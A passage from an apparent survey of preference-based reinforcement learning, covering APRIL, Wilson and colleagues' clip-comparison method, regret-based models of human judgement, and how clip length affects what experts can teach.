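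This shortcut can lower the quality of the questions. Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem is about the best of all possible pairs, which may not include the remembered run. According to Akrour and colleagues, a learner that first takes the run with the highest expected utility and then adds the most useful partner gets a pair worth at least 75% of the best one, assuming error-free answers. The remembered run should have a high expected utility because it has beaten everything else the expert has seen, but a run she hasn't seen may have a higher one. The 75% guarantee therefore makes the shortcut plausible but doesn't strictly apply to it. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues still listed the size of the loss as an open question.

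It also assumes that she remembers the best run well. If she watched it ten runs ago, she may be comparing the new one with a vague impression, and replaying the old run would reduce the saving. A wrong answer can make a worse run the standard for later comparisons. The 2013 and 2014 methods add a noise model for such mistakes. The comparison is also only fair if all runs begin in nearly the same situation.

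People have used the arrangement successfully on a very small problem. In 2013, the researchers themselves taught an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, to drive up to another robot with its lights on. After each run, the expert covered the front or back sensors to signal "better" or "worse" than the previous best, then put the robot back at its starting point. In all five repetitions, the robot learned to reach its target after five answers. In one of them the third answer was a mistake, but the robot recovered one round later. The task had only 16 states and five actions, all defined by hand.

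### APRIL against inverse reinforcement learning

The main test of APRIL measured how many comparisons it needs to match a learner that starts with an expert demonstration. Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with Abbeel and Ng's method on two standard problems and averaged the results over 101 repetitions. They again used a program as the expert.

The first problem is a simplified cancer treatment. The patient's state consists of tumour size and toxicity, and each month the policy sets a drug dose between 0 and 1. Doses above 0.5 shrink the tumour but raise the toxicity. The simulated expert prefers whichever treatment ends with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. Inverse reinforcement learning found the optimal policy at its second iteration, whereas APRIL needed about 15. The researchers suggest that inverse reinforcement learning was faster because the expert's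 run spends much of its time with no tumour and no toxicity, so the learner gives that state the highest weight and heads for it as fast as possible.

In the second problem, mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to climb out. The simulated expert prefers the run that reaches the top sooner or, if neither reaches it, the one that gets closer. Inverse reinforcement learning took about seven iterations. A run ends at the top, so the top never appears among the clusters, and the reward has to make every other place unattractive. APRIL again caught up after about 15 iterations. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, didn't catch up on either problem within the iterations tested.

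Each APRIL iteration requires the expert to watch one run and give one answer. Inverse reinforcement learning started with a run by the expert, which the comparison doesn't count, but its iterations require nothing more from her because the machine is only recomputing its reward and policy. The iteration counts, 2 against 15 and 7 against 15, therefore don't measure the expert's effort. They are easier to interpret as showing that, on these two problems, about 15 yes-or-no answers were as useful as one expert run.

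Whether that is a good rate depends on how hard the run is to obtain. For mountain car, a person with a joystick could probably supply one in a minute. For cancer treatment, only a doctor who already knew the best sequence of doses for the patient could supply one. For a swarm, no such run exists, so a method that needs one can't be used, and comparisons are better however many they take.

The simulated expert also made the test easier than real use would be. It never forgot the best run, became tired or misjudged two similar treatments. Both problems have only two state variables, compared with the ten readings of the 2011 robot, and neither involves a swarm. The result shows that the learner can learn a lot from a few answers if they are reliable and it chooses its questions well. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a talk on the field's later development, Akrour (2024)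 says that current methods with deep neural networks need more than 500 answers, which he calls orders of magnitude more than the earlier active methods needed. He regards that as unrealistic for a single user. But the deep methods tackle much larger problems, and solving a reinforcement learning problem between questions, as APRIL does, is difficult at that scale.

### Does the expert have to judge visitation densities?

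Wilson and colleagues objected that the 2011 method requires too much of the expert. They say she must express preferences over "approximate state visitation densities" and know the expected performance of the policies she sees. They also argue that runs must be long, because a short run gives a poor estimate of how much time a policy spends in each state.

The first point confuses what the learner computes with what the expert sees. The list of time fractions is a kind of visitation density, but the expert never looks at it. She watches a robot and says whether it did better than before. If every quantity in the learner's model counted as a demand on the expert, Wilson's own method would be open to the same objection, since she would have to calculate the average step-by-step distance between a clip and her target policy's behaviour.

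The densities limit what the expert can teach. Suppose one patrol robot spends the first half of its run at the door and the second half at the window, while another does the reverse. Their time fractions are identical, so the two runs have the same utility under any weights. If she firmly prefers one run, the learner cannot account for her answer.

The 2011 paper describes the expert as ranking policies, although she sees only one run of each. This makes no difference if a policy is deterministic, always starts in the same place and meets no disturbances. But in the two-robot task the robots started at random positions, so an unlucky start could make a good policy look bad. The expert doesn't have to know a policy's average performance, but the learner needs her answer about one run to be a fair guide to it. APRIL partly addresses this by defining utility on runs and itself averaging over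 several runs of each candidate (11 in the cancer test), but the run it then shows the expert can still be atypical.

A whole run need not be long. The cancer treatments lasted 12 steps, about the same as the ten-step clips in most of Wilson's own experiments. But the maze runs lasted 2,000 steps, so the objection is reasonable there, though the problem has little to do with estimating densities. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged at the end of the 2011 paper, and again in 2012, that an expert may like or dislike only one fragment of a run. An expert who rejects a 2,000-step run because of one clumsy turn knows what was wrong with it, but can only say that the run was worse. The learner then has to work out which states or actions earned the preference, which Wirth and colleagues call the temporal credit assignment problem.

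## When the expert compares short clips from the same starting state

A clumsy turn is much easier to spot in a ten-step clip than in a run of 2,000 steps. In the 2012 method of Wilson and colleagues, the learner asks each question by putting a simulator into some state, running two policies from there for $K$ steps and showing the expert both clips. She picks the clip closer to what her target policy would have done from that state. Neither policy has an easier start, because both clips begin in the same state.

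From her answers the learner estimates the target policy directly, without any reinforcement learning.

### How the model predicts an answer

A candidate policy is a list of weights $\theta$. The learner describes each state by features $\phi(s)$. In mountain car, for example, these are the car's position and velocity and six of their powers and products. Each action $a$ has its own weights $\theta_a$, and the policy chooses it with probability

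$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta_a \cdot \phi(s)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b \cdot \phi(s)}}.$$

The model assumes that the expert's target policy is one of these candidates. To say how close a clip is to a policy, it first needs a distance between two clips $\tau$ and $\tau'$. Wilson and colleagues compare them step by step and add up the differences:

$$f(\tau, \tau') = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \big( \lVert s_t - s'_t \rVert + \lVert a_t - a'_t \rVert \big).$$

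A policy that chooses actions at random can produce many different clips from one state, so the distance from a clip to a policy is an average over them:

$$d(\tau, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[f(\tau, \tau')\big], \qquad \text{with } \tau' \text{ starting where } \tau \text{ starts}.$$

The probit curve turns the difference between the two distances into a probability:

$$P(\text{A preferred} \mid \theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\tau_B, \theta) - d(\tau_A, \theta)}{\sigma_r}\right).$$

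If both clips are equally far from the target policy, the expert's answer is a coin flip. (The survey by Wirth and colleagues prints the difference the other way round, which would make her prefer the clip that is farther away.)

Suppose a cart on a rail moves 0.2 m to the left or right at each step, and each clip has two steps. Clip A goes right twice. Clip B goes right and then left. The target policy goes right with probability 0.9 at every step, so it can produce four different runs:

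| Target policy's run | Probability | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 0.81 | 0 | 0.8 |
| right, left | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0 |
| left, right | 0.09 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| left, left | 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The 0.8 in the first row, for instance, is the sum of the 0.4 m between the carts' final positions and the 0.4 difference between their second moves. Weighted by their probabilities, the distances average 0.2 for A and 0.768 for B. With $\sigma_r = 1$, the value in the paper, the expert picks A with probability $\Phi(0.568)$, or 0.715.

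The learner isn't given the target policy, so it repeats the calculation for other candidates. For a policy that goes left with probability 0.9, the average distances are 1.8 and 1.088, and the probability that the expert picks A is 0.238. If these were the only two candidates and were equally probable beforehand, her choice of A would raise the probability of the first policy to $0.715/(0.715 + 0.238)$, or 75%.

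The result depends on the units. If the learner measured the same cart in centimetres instead of metres, every distance would be 100 times larger, and the model would imply that the same expert almost never makes mistakes, unless someone also changed $\sigma_r$.

### From answers to a policy

Before the first answer, the model gives every weight a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2 = 2$. This favours small weights, which make a policy less decisive. If $\tau_i^+$ is the clip the expert picked in her $i$-th answer and $\tau_i^-$ the other one, the posterior after $n$ answers is

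$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\tau_i^-, \theta) - d(\tau_i^+, \theta)}{\sigma_r}\right).$$

The formula gives the relative probability of any two candidates, but it cannot easily be summed over all possible weights. Wilson and colleagues therefore use Hybrid Monte Carlo to sample policies from the posterior. This method treats $\theta$ as the position of a ball on a surface that is lowest where the posterior is highest.

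1. Give the ball a push in a random direction.
2. Let it roll for a while, using the slope of the surface to update its speed.
3. Accept the place where it ends up, or return to the old one, with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulated motion.
4. Record the position and repeat.

The slope pushes the ball towards probable policies, and the ball's momentum can carry it far in one move. A method that tried small random changes to 100 weights would explore much more slowly.

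To compute the slope, the learner has to know how $d(\tau, \theta)$ changes with each weight. The weights affect which actions the policy takes but not how the world responds, so the derivative involves only the policy's own probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial d(\tau, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ f(\tau, \tau') \sum_{k} \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log \pi_\theta(a'_k \mid s'_k) \right].$$

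The learner estimates this average by simulating the policy several times from the clip's starting state. To bring a policy closer to a clip, it makes the actions in nearby simulated runs more probable than those in distant ones. (The published formula has an extra minus sign in front, which anyone implementing the method should leave out.)

When the questions end, the learner returns the sampled policy with the highest posterior probability. Averaging over the sample would also be possible.

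Sampling policies this way is convenient but takes a lot of computation. Akrour and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that the learner must run a candidate policy many times to find out how well it agrees with an answer. With 50 answers and 20 simulated runs for each, a single calculation of the slope takes 1,000 short runs, and each move of the ball requires many such calculations. This takes none of the expert's time, but it requires a fast simulator.

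### Two ways to choose the question

Wilson and colleagues propose two rules for choosing a question. Both draw starting states from a distribution that the designer supplies.

*Query by disagreement* draws a starting state and two policies from the current posterior. It runs both policies several times and measures the average distance between their clips. If this exceeds a threshold, the expert sees one clip from each policy. Otherwise the learner draws a new state and two new policies. If no pair exceeds the threshold after a fixed number of attempts, the learner uses the pair with the largest average distance.

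With $\sigma_r = 1$, the threshold is about 1.64, because $\Phi(1.64) = 0.95$. If one of the two policies were the target and always behaved the same way, an expert would pick its clip at least 95% of the time on any question that meets the threshold. In the cart example, the two policies' clips differ by 1.63 on average, just under the threshold, so the learner would reject the question. Clips that differ visibly are also easier to judge, which Wilson and colleagues count as an advantage for the expert.

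The rule adapts query by committee, a method for training classifiers that has theoretical guarantees of efficiency. Wilson and colleagues don't prove similar guarantees for clips. The rule takes little compute because each attempt involves only two policies, but it ignores what the rest of the posterior predicts. If one of the two policies is an outlier, the clips may look very different even though nearly every other candidate predicts the same answer, so the question yields little information.

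*Expected belief change* avoids this by generating a set of candidate questions and estimating how much the answer to each would change the posterior. For an answer $y$, which can be A or B, it measures the change by the total difference between the old and new posteriors, then weights the two possible answers by how probable they are:

$$H = \sum_{y} P(y \mid D) \int \big| P(\theta \mid D) - P(\theta \mid D, y) \big| \, d\theta.$$

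By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is the old one multiplied by $P(y \mid \theta)/P(y \mid D)$. Because there are only two answers, the expression simplifies to

$$H = 2\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\big[\, \lvert P(\text{A} \mid \theta) - P(\text{A} \mid D) \rvert \,\big].$$

This rule also measures disagreement, but over the expert's answer instead of over the clips. A question scores highly if some probable candidates predict A and others predict B. For the two cart policies, each prediction is 0.24 from the average of the two, which gives an expected belief change of 0.48. If both had predicted A with probability 0.7, the expected change would be zero.

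For every candidate question, the learner must simulate runs to get a prediction from each policy in its sample. Wilson and colleagues found this rule about ten times slower than query by disagreement. Neither rule accounts for whether the candidates differ in quality, whereas APRIL's criterion counts only finding a better run.

### Four experiments

Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four standard control problems. For each, they designed a nearly optimal target policy by hand, and a program answered the questions by comparing the clips with that policy. After a given number of answers, they measured the average return of the learner's best policy.

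| Task | Target behaviour | Policy weights | Clip length in steps | Benefit of choosing questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | swing a two-link robot up into a handstand | 12 | 10 | small |
| Mountain car | rock back and forth to get out of a valley | 16 | 10 | large |
| Cart-pole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 12 | 10 or 20 | large |
| Bicycle | stay upright | 100 | 300 | small |

The paper's text gives a cart-pole clip length of 10 steps and averages the results over 20 repetitions, but the caption of the results figure gives 20 steps and 50 repetitions.

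The learner found the target policy on all four tasks, even with random questions. On mountain car, however, it needed more than 500 random questions to do as well as it did with 50 chosen by expected belief change. Choosing questions this way also helped a lot on cart-pole. Wilson and colleagues found that many of the random pairs on these two tasks were hard to tell apart, and that later questions tended to resemble earlier ones. They attribute this to plateaus, large regions of weights that all produce nearly the same behaviour. Two policies drawn at random often lie on the same plateau, and the learner then gets very little information about either from the expert's answer.

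On acrobot, 25 random questions were enough to identify the target, so selecting the questions could help only a little. Selection also helped little on the bicycle, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to the long clips and the choice of starting states. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle.

The mountain car result is impressive, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure reduces the number of questions. The random method ignores the expert's earlier answers because it draws its two policies from the prior, while both active rules draw theirs from the posterior. Some of the tenfold reduction may therefore come from showing clips of policies that are still plausible given those answers. The experiments didn't test random pairs drawn from the posterior, which would have separated this effect from the effect of how the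 active rules choose questions.

### What the experiments leave open

The simulated expert measured closeness with the same distance as the learner's model of the expert, and it made the kind of mistakes that model predicted. The experiments therefore test whether the learner can recover a policy when the model is right, but they can't show whether the model describes people. Christiano and colleagues adopted the general form of Wilson's questions in 2017 but thought it unclear whether the method could handle complex tasks or real human answers.

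The distance has to be scaled carefully even on the small tasks. In the bicycle simulator, pushing on the handlebars is an action of size 1 and shifting the rider's weight is one of size 0.02. If the learner uses these numbers unscaled, pushing the wrong way adds 2 to the distance and leaning the wrong way adds only 0.04. Similarly, the bicycle counts as fallen when it tilts 12 degrees, or 0.21 radians, so the difference between riding upright and falling over adds only about 0.2 per step. A designer can rescale the numbers, but that requires knowing which differences matter, and a reward function would express the same knowledge. Wirth and colleagues add that Euclidean distances are hard to use when states have many dimensions, and that a suitable distance may be hard to define when states aren't continuous.

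The learner also depends on a simulator that can start from any state. It uses the simulator to make the clips, choose which questions to ask, and evaluate candidate policies against all the earlier answers. A physical robot could at most be used to make the clips, and only if someone could keep returning it to exactly the same state.

The learner ends up with a policy and no reward, so it can't improve through practice between questions the way Akrour's robot did. It could score practice runs only by their distance from a policy it is still trying to identify. A policy is also harder to transfer than a reward. If someone fits the bicycle with heavier wheels, a reward for staying upright still describes the goal, but the learned steering weights may be wrong, and the expert may have to answer new questions.

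### What the expert must know

Wilson and colleagues consider short clips easier to assess than whole solutions, and the expert surely needs less time and has less to remember. But she still has to know what her target policy would do from the state on the screen well enough to tell which of two attempts resembles it more.

Choosing the better clip may be easy for a bicycle that is nearly upright. Mountain car is harder, because a good policy sometimes drives away from the goal to gain speed. A person who knows only that the car should reach the top may prefer the clip in which it gets closer, which is the wrong answer from many states. If she watched whole runs, she could see which car got out of the valley, but to answer correctly from ten steps, she needs to understand how the task works.

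In 2014, Akrour and colleagues listed the expert's ability to compare "sub-behaviours" among Wilson's assumptions. This assumption is hardest to meet in unusual states. An expert may know how a robot should walk but have no idea how it should move its legs when it is falling sideways. The model still assumes that her target policy covers every state from which a question may start, and that her answers are equally reliable in all of them when the distances are the same.

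### Whether people judge by closeness to a policy

Even an expert who knows her target policy may not judge clips by their distance from it. Suppose her policy passes a post on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A clip that heads straight for the post, midway between the two paths, is on average as close to her policy as a clean pass on either side. The model therefore predicts that she will choose each equally often, but no sensible person would be indifferent. Similarly, a clip in which the robot makes the right movement half a second late can be far from the target at every step, although most viewers would call it nearly right.

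Summed reward, the basis of Christiano's model, has a different weakness on short clips. In mountain car, the reward is a fixed penalty for every step until the car reaches the top, so any two ten-step clips that don't get there have the same total. An expert who judged by summed reward would have no preference between a car building up speed and one standing still. Wilson's expert could tell them apart because she compares both with a policy that reaches the top.

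*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates the same weakness with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall and is about to crash when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, because the crash hasn't happened yet, but the paper's authors suspect that most people would prefer the second. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how much the behaviour lowers the best return still attainable. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the return from acting optimally throughout, then

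$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big( V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big), \qquad P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\tau_B) - \text{regret}(\tau_A))}}.$$

Like Wilson's distance, regret compares a clip with ideal behaviour, but it measures how much reward a departure loses instead of how large the departure is. Passing the post on the other side loses no reward if both sides are equally good, however far that path is from the expert's usual one. A slight turn of the wheel beside a cliff has a small distance but a very large regret. Regret seems much closer to how a person would judge the clips.

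There is some evidence for Wilson's idea that people look at the quality of decisions as well as the rewards within the clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) treats regret as a better model of real human preferences than summed reward. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the 2022 work found that regret fitted a set of human answers better and led to reward functions that matched people's preferences more closely. These results don't support Wilson's particular distance, because the comparison was between regret and summed reward.

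An expert also needs to know a lot to judge clips by regret. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a person may not know the optimal policy, and so can't meaningfully estimate how far a clip falls short of it. The same objection applies to Wilson's target policy. *SP3O* instead assumes that she adds up the rewards in the clip and then estimates how well the policy she is watching would do afterwards. If one robot is moving towards a goal and another away from it, she can prefer the first even when their average distance from the goal is the same. She only needs to imagine each robot carrying on as it is. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) similarly adds the value of the last state to the rewards in the clip, and treats that value as the person's belief about what will follow. But on mountain car, a viewer who doesn't understand why the car is reversing may still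 be wrong about what will follow.

A designer could try to avoid the problem by asking about closeness explicitly, as in "Which clip is more like what you would do?" But many drivers in Basu's study failed to recognise their own style or preferred another, so the question should at least be about what the expert wants the machine to do. The 2025 work on influencing humans tests whether designers can bring people's answers into line with a chosen model by showing them additional measurements, training them beforehand or rewording the question.

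It is also possible to keep closeness as a rule for learning without asking people to judge it. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, trained policies to be closer to the clips people preferred than to the ones they rejected. Their distance compares only actions:

$$d(\pi, \tau) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)} \lVert a - a_t \rVert.$$

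The learner considers what the policy would do in the states that each clip actually visited, so it doesn't have to simulate anything, and the two clips can start in different places. The people who compared the clips followed ordinary instructions about the task. For a running robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which it got farther and, if both did about equally well, the clip in which it staggered less.

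With 100 to 500 human comparisons per task and a large collection of recorded runs, An and colleagues' method averaged 79 on six walking and running datasets, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The best version of a method that first learned a reward averaged 68. On two datasets in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, An and colleagues' method averaged 76 and the reward-learning method 48. An and colleagues changed too much for these results to validate Wilson's model of the expert. The results do show that a learner can use closeness to get a good policy from real people's answers, even when nobody asked those people which clip was closer to their own behaviour.

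## How long the clips should be

An expert who watches a whole run sees how everything turned out, but watching takes a long time, ranking errors are more likely (as Akrour and colleagues argued in 2014), and her answer doesn't show which part of the run decided it. Short clips largely avoid these problems, but most end before the consequences appear, so the expert has to guess what would have followed.

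### Single frames against clips

Christiano and colleagues tested the shortest possible clips on their simulated robots by replacing each clip with a single time step. A program that knew the true reward answered 700 comparisons with clips and 700 with single steps. The learner did worse with single steps, and the researchers judged that it would have needed significantly more comparisons to catch up. This is probably because comparing two steps gives information about the reward in only two situations, while comparing two clips gives information about many. People's confusion over still pictures can't explain the loss, since a program gave the answers.

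Longer clips were generally significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. Which matters more depends on how the expert spends her time. Christiano's raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, so trimming those further saved little time. For longer clips, rating time grew roughly linearly with length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to use the shortest clips in this linear range, and settled on one to two seconds.

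The right clip length depends on the task. One or two seconds may be enough to see whether a robot is running well, but far too little to judge a plan whose results take ten seconds to appear. In the Atari games, people often found longer clips easier to judge because they gave more context. In Q*bert, the learner trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were confusing.

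### What the expert has to add to a clip

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* uses the name partial return for the sum of the rewards in a clip, on which Christiano's model is based. The alternative, regret, also takes account of where the clip leaves the robot. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip of $L$ steps has a simple form:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t + V^*(s_L)\Big].$$

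The bracket contains what the clip actually collected plus the best return still attainable from its last state.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* gives an example in which a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each last two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. In one the robot walks towards the goal, and in the other it walks away. Suppose both clips start ten steps from the goal, where the best attainable return is −10. After two steps towards the goal, the robot needs eight more, for a total return of −10 and a regret of 0. After two steps away, it needs 12 more, for a total return of −14 and a regret of 4. Each wrong step adds 2 to the regret because the robot needs another step to undo it.

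Here, an expert who judges by partial return would be equally likely to pick either clip, while one who judges by regret would pick the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 98%.

The expert can't see the term $V^*(s_L)$ and has to supply it herself. It is zero if the clip runs to the end of the task. If both clips do so, start in the same state, and show actions with predictable results, partial return and regret always favour the same clip. The choice between them therefore matters mostly for clips that stop early.

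### Which account fits people better

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* studied how people judge clips using a game in which a delivery van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Each move costs 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, and some squares hold a coin (+1) or a roadblock (−1). Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving before they compared any clips. Since participants were supposed to have these values in mind, the paper could use them to calculate the partial return and the regret of every clip. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, it had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

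Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, though neither predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return, and 0.69 for a coin toss. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the participant's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54%.

In a more direct test, the researchers looked at pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount. Participants still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, or worsened it less, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. People evidently care about where the van ends up as well as the reward it collects during the clip.

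The researchers designed the game so that bad driving is easy to recognise but the best route is hard to work out from most squares. The participants so can't have been calculating regret exactly, and a rough sense of whether the van was making progress was apparently enough. But they had just learned the rules and practised, and an expert watching an unfamiliar machine may be much worse at judging its progress.

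A learner also needed fewer answers under the better account, which assumes regret. With between 18 and 90 answers, it found near-optimal routes more often under that assumption. With about 180 or more, it found them under either assumption.

### What short clips leave undetermined

Even perfectly consistent answers about short clips may not contain enough information to determine the best behavior. Suppose a robot can give up on a task immediately, for a reward of −10, or finish it by a detour of two steps. If each step of the detour has a reward of −4, the detour is better, with a total of −8. If each step has a reward of −6, the total is −12 and giving up is better. An expert who always chooses the higher partial return answers every one-step comparison identically in the two cases, since −4 and −6 are both higher than −10, so the answers don't determine whether the robot should take the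 detour.

Two-step clips solve this problem because the expert can compare the whole detour with giving up. But they fail in the same way on a three-step detour, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* shows how to build such a task for any fixed clip length. Occasional mistakes by the expert help if she makes them more often when the difference between the clips is small, because their frequency then shows how large the difference is. An expert who judges by regret avoids the problem even with one-step clips. She prefers the first step of the detour exactly when the detour is worth taking, but to do this she must already know whether it is, which is what the learner is trying to find out.

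Comparing clips of equal length also can't show whether the robot should hurry, because a constant added to every step's reward changes both clips' totals by the same amount. Such a constant can reverse the goal of a task that ends on success. With a reward of −1 per step, the van should reach its destination quickly, but with +1 it should drive around forever. This problem doesn't arise in Christiano's work, where all attempts are equally long. The delivery game's designers instead collected a second batch of answers about pairs in which one clip could end early, so that the constant no longer cancelled out. Without that batch, the learner that assumed partial return did worse than a van moving at random.

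### When the learner mistakes an advantage for a reward

Most learners assume partial return. If the expert really judges by regret, the numbers they learn aren't rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* shows that they approximate the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is the regret of a single action with the sign reversed. In the example with the goal, the true reward is −1 for every step. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it.

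If the learner gets these numbers exactly right, the mistake does no harm. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so the highest possible total for a run is 0, and only optimal behaviour reaches it. Learning is even easier than with the true reward because the learner can tell immediately from each step's score whether the step was right. This may explain why Christiano's method works so well in practice although it describes people poorly. The learner could also skip reinforcement learning and take the action with the highest score.

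The scores are estimates, so the best action in a state may not score 0. Suppose every score is 1.5 too high, an error that comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal. A step towards the goal now scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. A robot that maximises its total score gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it does better by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. The harm depends on whether loops like this one, which return the robot to the state it started in, have a positive total. A robot that simply takes the highest-scoring action in each state isn't affected, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which action that is.

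Like a learned policy, learned advantages also transfer badly. If someone moves the walls, they still favour the old route.

The distinction also affects chatbots, where people usually compare whole replies and the learner treats each reply as a single action. Under partial return, comparisons of these one-step clips can't show how much later turns of a conversation should count, and developers have in effect given those turns zero weight. If the scores are exact advantages, this choice doesn't matter, because the best attainable total of later scores is zero after any reply.

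### How the best length depends on the expert

Assmus and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula. The forecast that their expert adds to a clip's rewards may be wrong by up to $\nu$. If she watches $N$ steps in total, and each comparison shows her two clips of $L$ steps, she can make $N/2L$ comparisons. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, the error in the estimated value of a policy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

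$$\frac{\sqrt{L \ln(2/\delta) / N}}{1-\gamma} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

The fraction is the error from averaging over a limited number of clips. A clip's value, including the forecast, can be anywhere between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ regardless of its length, but longer clips leave the learner with fewer to average. The other term is the forecasting error, which shrinks as clips get longer because the forecast begins later and is discounted more.

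Suppose the expert watches 100,000 steps, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\delta$ is 0.05. A policy can then be worth at most 100. If her forecasts may be wrong by up to 20, the formula gives these limits:

| Clip length in steps | Error from averaging | Error from forecasting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| 230 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

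The best clip length in this case is about 230 steps. If the expert watches ten times as many steps, it rises to about 370, because the learner needs fewer clips per step watched. If her forecasts are never wrong by more than 2, single steps are best. So the best length depends heavily on how well the expert can predict what follows, which a designer seldom knows.

The formula probably overrates very short clips. It leaves out the time the expert needs to understand each new scene, which Christiano and colleagues found makes up most of the comparison time when clips are short. It also assumes that her forecasts can be as wrong after 200 steps as after one, although she would surely predict a robot's behaviour better after watching it for longer. The formula may overrate long clips too, because it leaves out the ranking errors that Akrour and colleagues expected from long runs.

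### Experiments with a judge who knows the future

Assmus and colleagues tested the prediction on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six different viewing budgets and averaged over 4,000 repetitions. The best length grew with the budget, as the formula implies.

They also compared SP3O, their learning method, with three methods that use whole runs, on HalfCheetah and two other simulated robots. SP3O used clips of 5, 20 or 50 steps, with the same total number of steps as two of the whole-run methods. When the runs were longest, SP3O beat all three methods on each robot with at least one of its clip lengths. As runs became longer, the whole-run methods mostly performed about the same or got worse, although one improved on the four-legged Ant.

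These results favour clips partly because of how the simulated judge worked. It used the rewards the robot collected after the clip ended instead of forecasting them. So when it judged a five-step clip, it had information about much of the remaining run, which a person watching only those five steps would not have. The experiments show that many local judgements can be more useful than a few global ones if the judge knows what happens next, but not that people can give such judgements.

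The number of answers is also far more than a person could supply. The judge answered each comparison 50 times so that the learner could estimate a probability. With runs of 1,000 steps and clips of five steps, matching the viewing budget takes 9,000 pairs per update, or 45 million answers over the 100 updates. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only situations where feedback is easy to obtain.

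In a further test, they trained a small language model to write less toxic text, with an automatic toxicity detector as the judge. SP3O compared single sentences, while its two competitors compared whole continuations. When the continuations were 64 tokens long (a few sentences), SP3O did about as well as the better competitor. With 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster than it had with 64, while both competitors became slower. Toxicity is unusually well suited to short clips, since a reader can usually recognise an insult without knowing how the text continues.

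### Teaching people how to judge

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used the delivery game, with clips of up to three moves, to test whether people can learn to judge clips by partial return or by regret. Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of the two and practised with feedback, and some of them then judged clips from a different game, about a spaceship. For a last group, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret).

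The table shows how often participants chose the clip that the intended rule favours, first without the change and then with it.

| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Teach the rule | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Teach the rule, then switch games | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

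Without any intervention, regret matched people's choices better than partial return in all four experiments, which supports the 2022 result. Regret also left less room for improvement. Showing people the number worked well for both rules, but in real use nobody can calculate it, because that requires knowing the reward the learner is trying to find. Teaching worked within the same game, but it roughly doubled the time participants needed.

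Regret training didn't carry over to the spaceship game, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, participants trained in regret averaged 2.4, while those trained in partial return averaged 1.2. Yet the regret group agreed with its rule more often, at 6.6 out of 7 compared with 4.8. They seem to have thought regret was the right way to judge but found it tiring to calculate. The researchers suggest encouraging people to estimate it by intuition.

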